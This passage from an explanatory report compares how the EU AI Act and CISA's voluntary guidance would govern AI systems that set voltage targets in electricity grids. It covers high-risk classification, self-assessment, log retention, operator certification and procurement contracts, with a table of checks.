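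Systems already in use by then may be exempt from the duties. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly or if public authorities use them. Systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A grid company that installs an AI system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to comply.

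It is also unclear whether a system that changes voltage targets counts as a safety component. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the term narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the state must have designated the company that uses it as a "critical entity". The draft classifies software that monitors grid stability for anomalies as high-risk, but not software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid if other systems handle the core safety functions.

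Oddly, a tool that only warns of instability would then be high-risk, while one that changes voltage targets to reduce losses might not be if its maker describes it as optimisation. Keeping the relays independent makes the grid safer, but it could also help the maker argue that the law does not apply.

However, the amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety, but still covers any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". A wrong voltage order could do so by helping to cause a blackout, so an assessor should treat a system that issues such orders as high-risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, human approval does not change the classification, because only the intended purpose counts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act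 means.

Even for a high-risk grid system, the Act would have the maker assess its own product, without an outside examiner. According to the amendment, among the uses in Annex III, independent assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems.

CISA's guidance already covers AI in grid control, but it is voluntary. It allows predictive models to be used close to the equipment, for example to detect anomalies, and says language models are likely to be used mostly in business networks. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

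| Check | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Authority by time scale | Not specified | Limit active control without a human; consider delays |
| Independent relays and local control | Not specified; mentions backup systems as an option | Fall back to conventional automation or manual control |
| Separate check on relay margins | Not specified | Set safe operating limits, with no mention of relays |
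| Silent, wrong or off | A person must be able to stop the system safely | Set limits for returning to non-AI control; plan how to bypass the system |
| Replay of past incidents | Testing against measures chosen beforehand | Testing in simulation and on realistic equipment |
| Running without authority | Not specified | Testing outside the live grid first |
| Records with accurate clocks | Automatic logs, but no required clock accuracy | Timestamps, inputs and outputs, but no required clock accuracy |
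| Named responsibility | Trained people with authority to oversee the system | Clear roles for everyone involved |

The Act's rule on logs does not guarantee that they will be kept until an investigation ends. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The European panel published its final report almost 11 months after the blackout, so a company could have deleted its logs after six months, before the investigation ended.

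In North America, NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, certifies the control-room operators who make decisions about voltage control and switching. This supports human approval and partly meets the requirement to name who is responsible. But certifying operators does not establish that an AI system's advice is sound or that its authority has suitable limits.

A grid company can close many of these gaps by contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that companies can use procurement documents to require suppliers to meet the high-risk standard, without revealing whether the state has designated the company as critical. The same documents could require the check on relay margins, the replay of past incidents, a year of running without authority to change settings, and clocks accurate to a few milliseconds.
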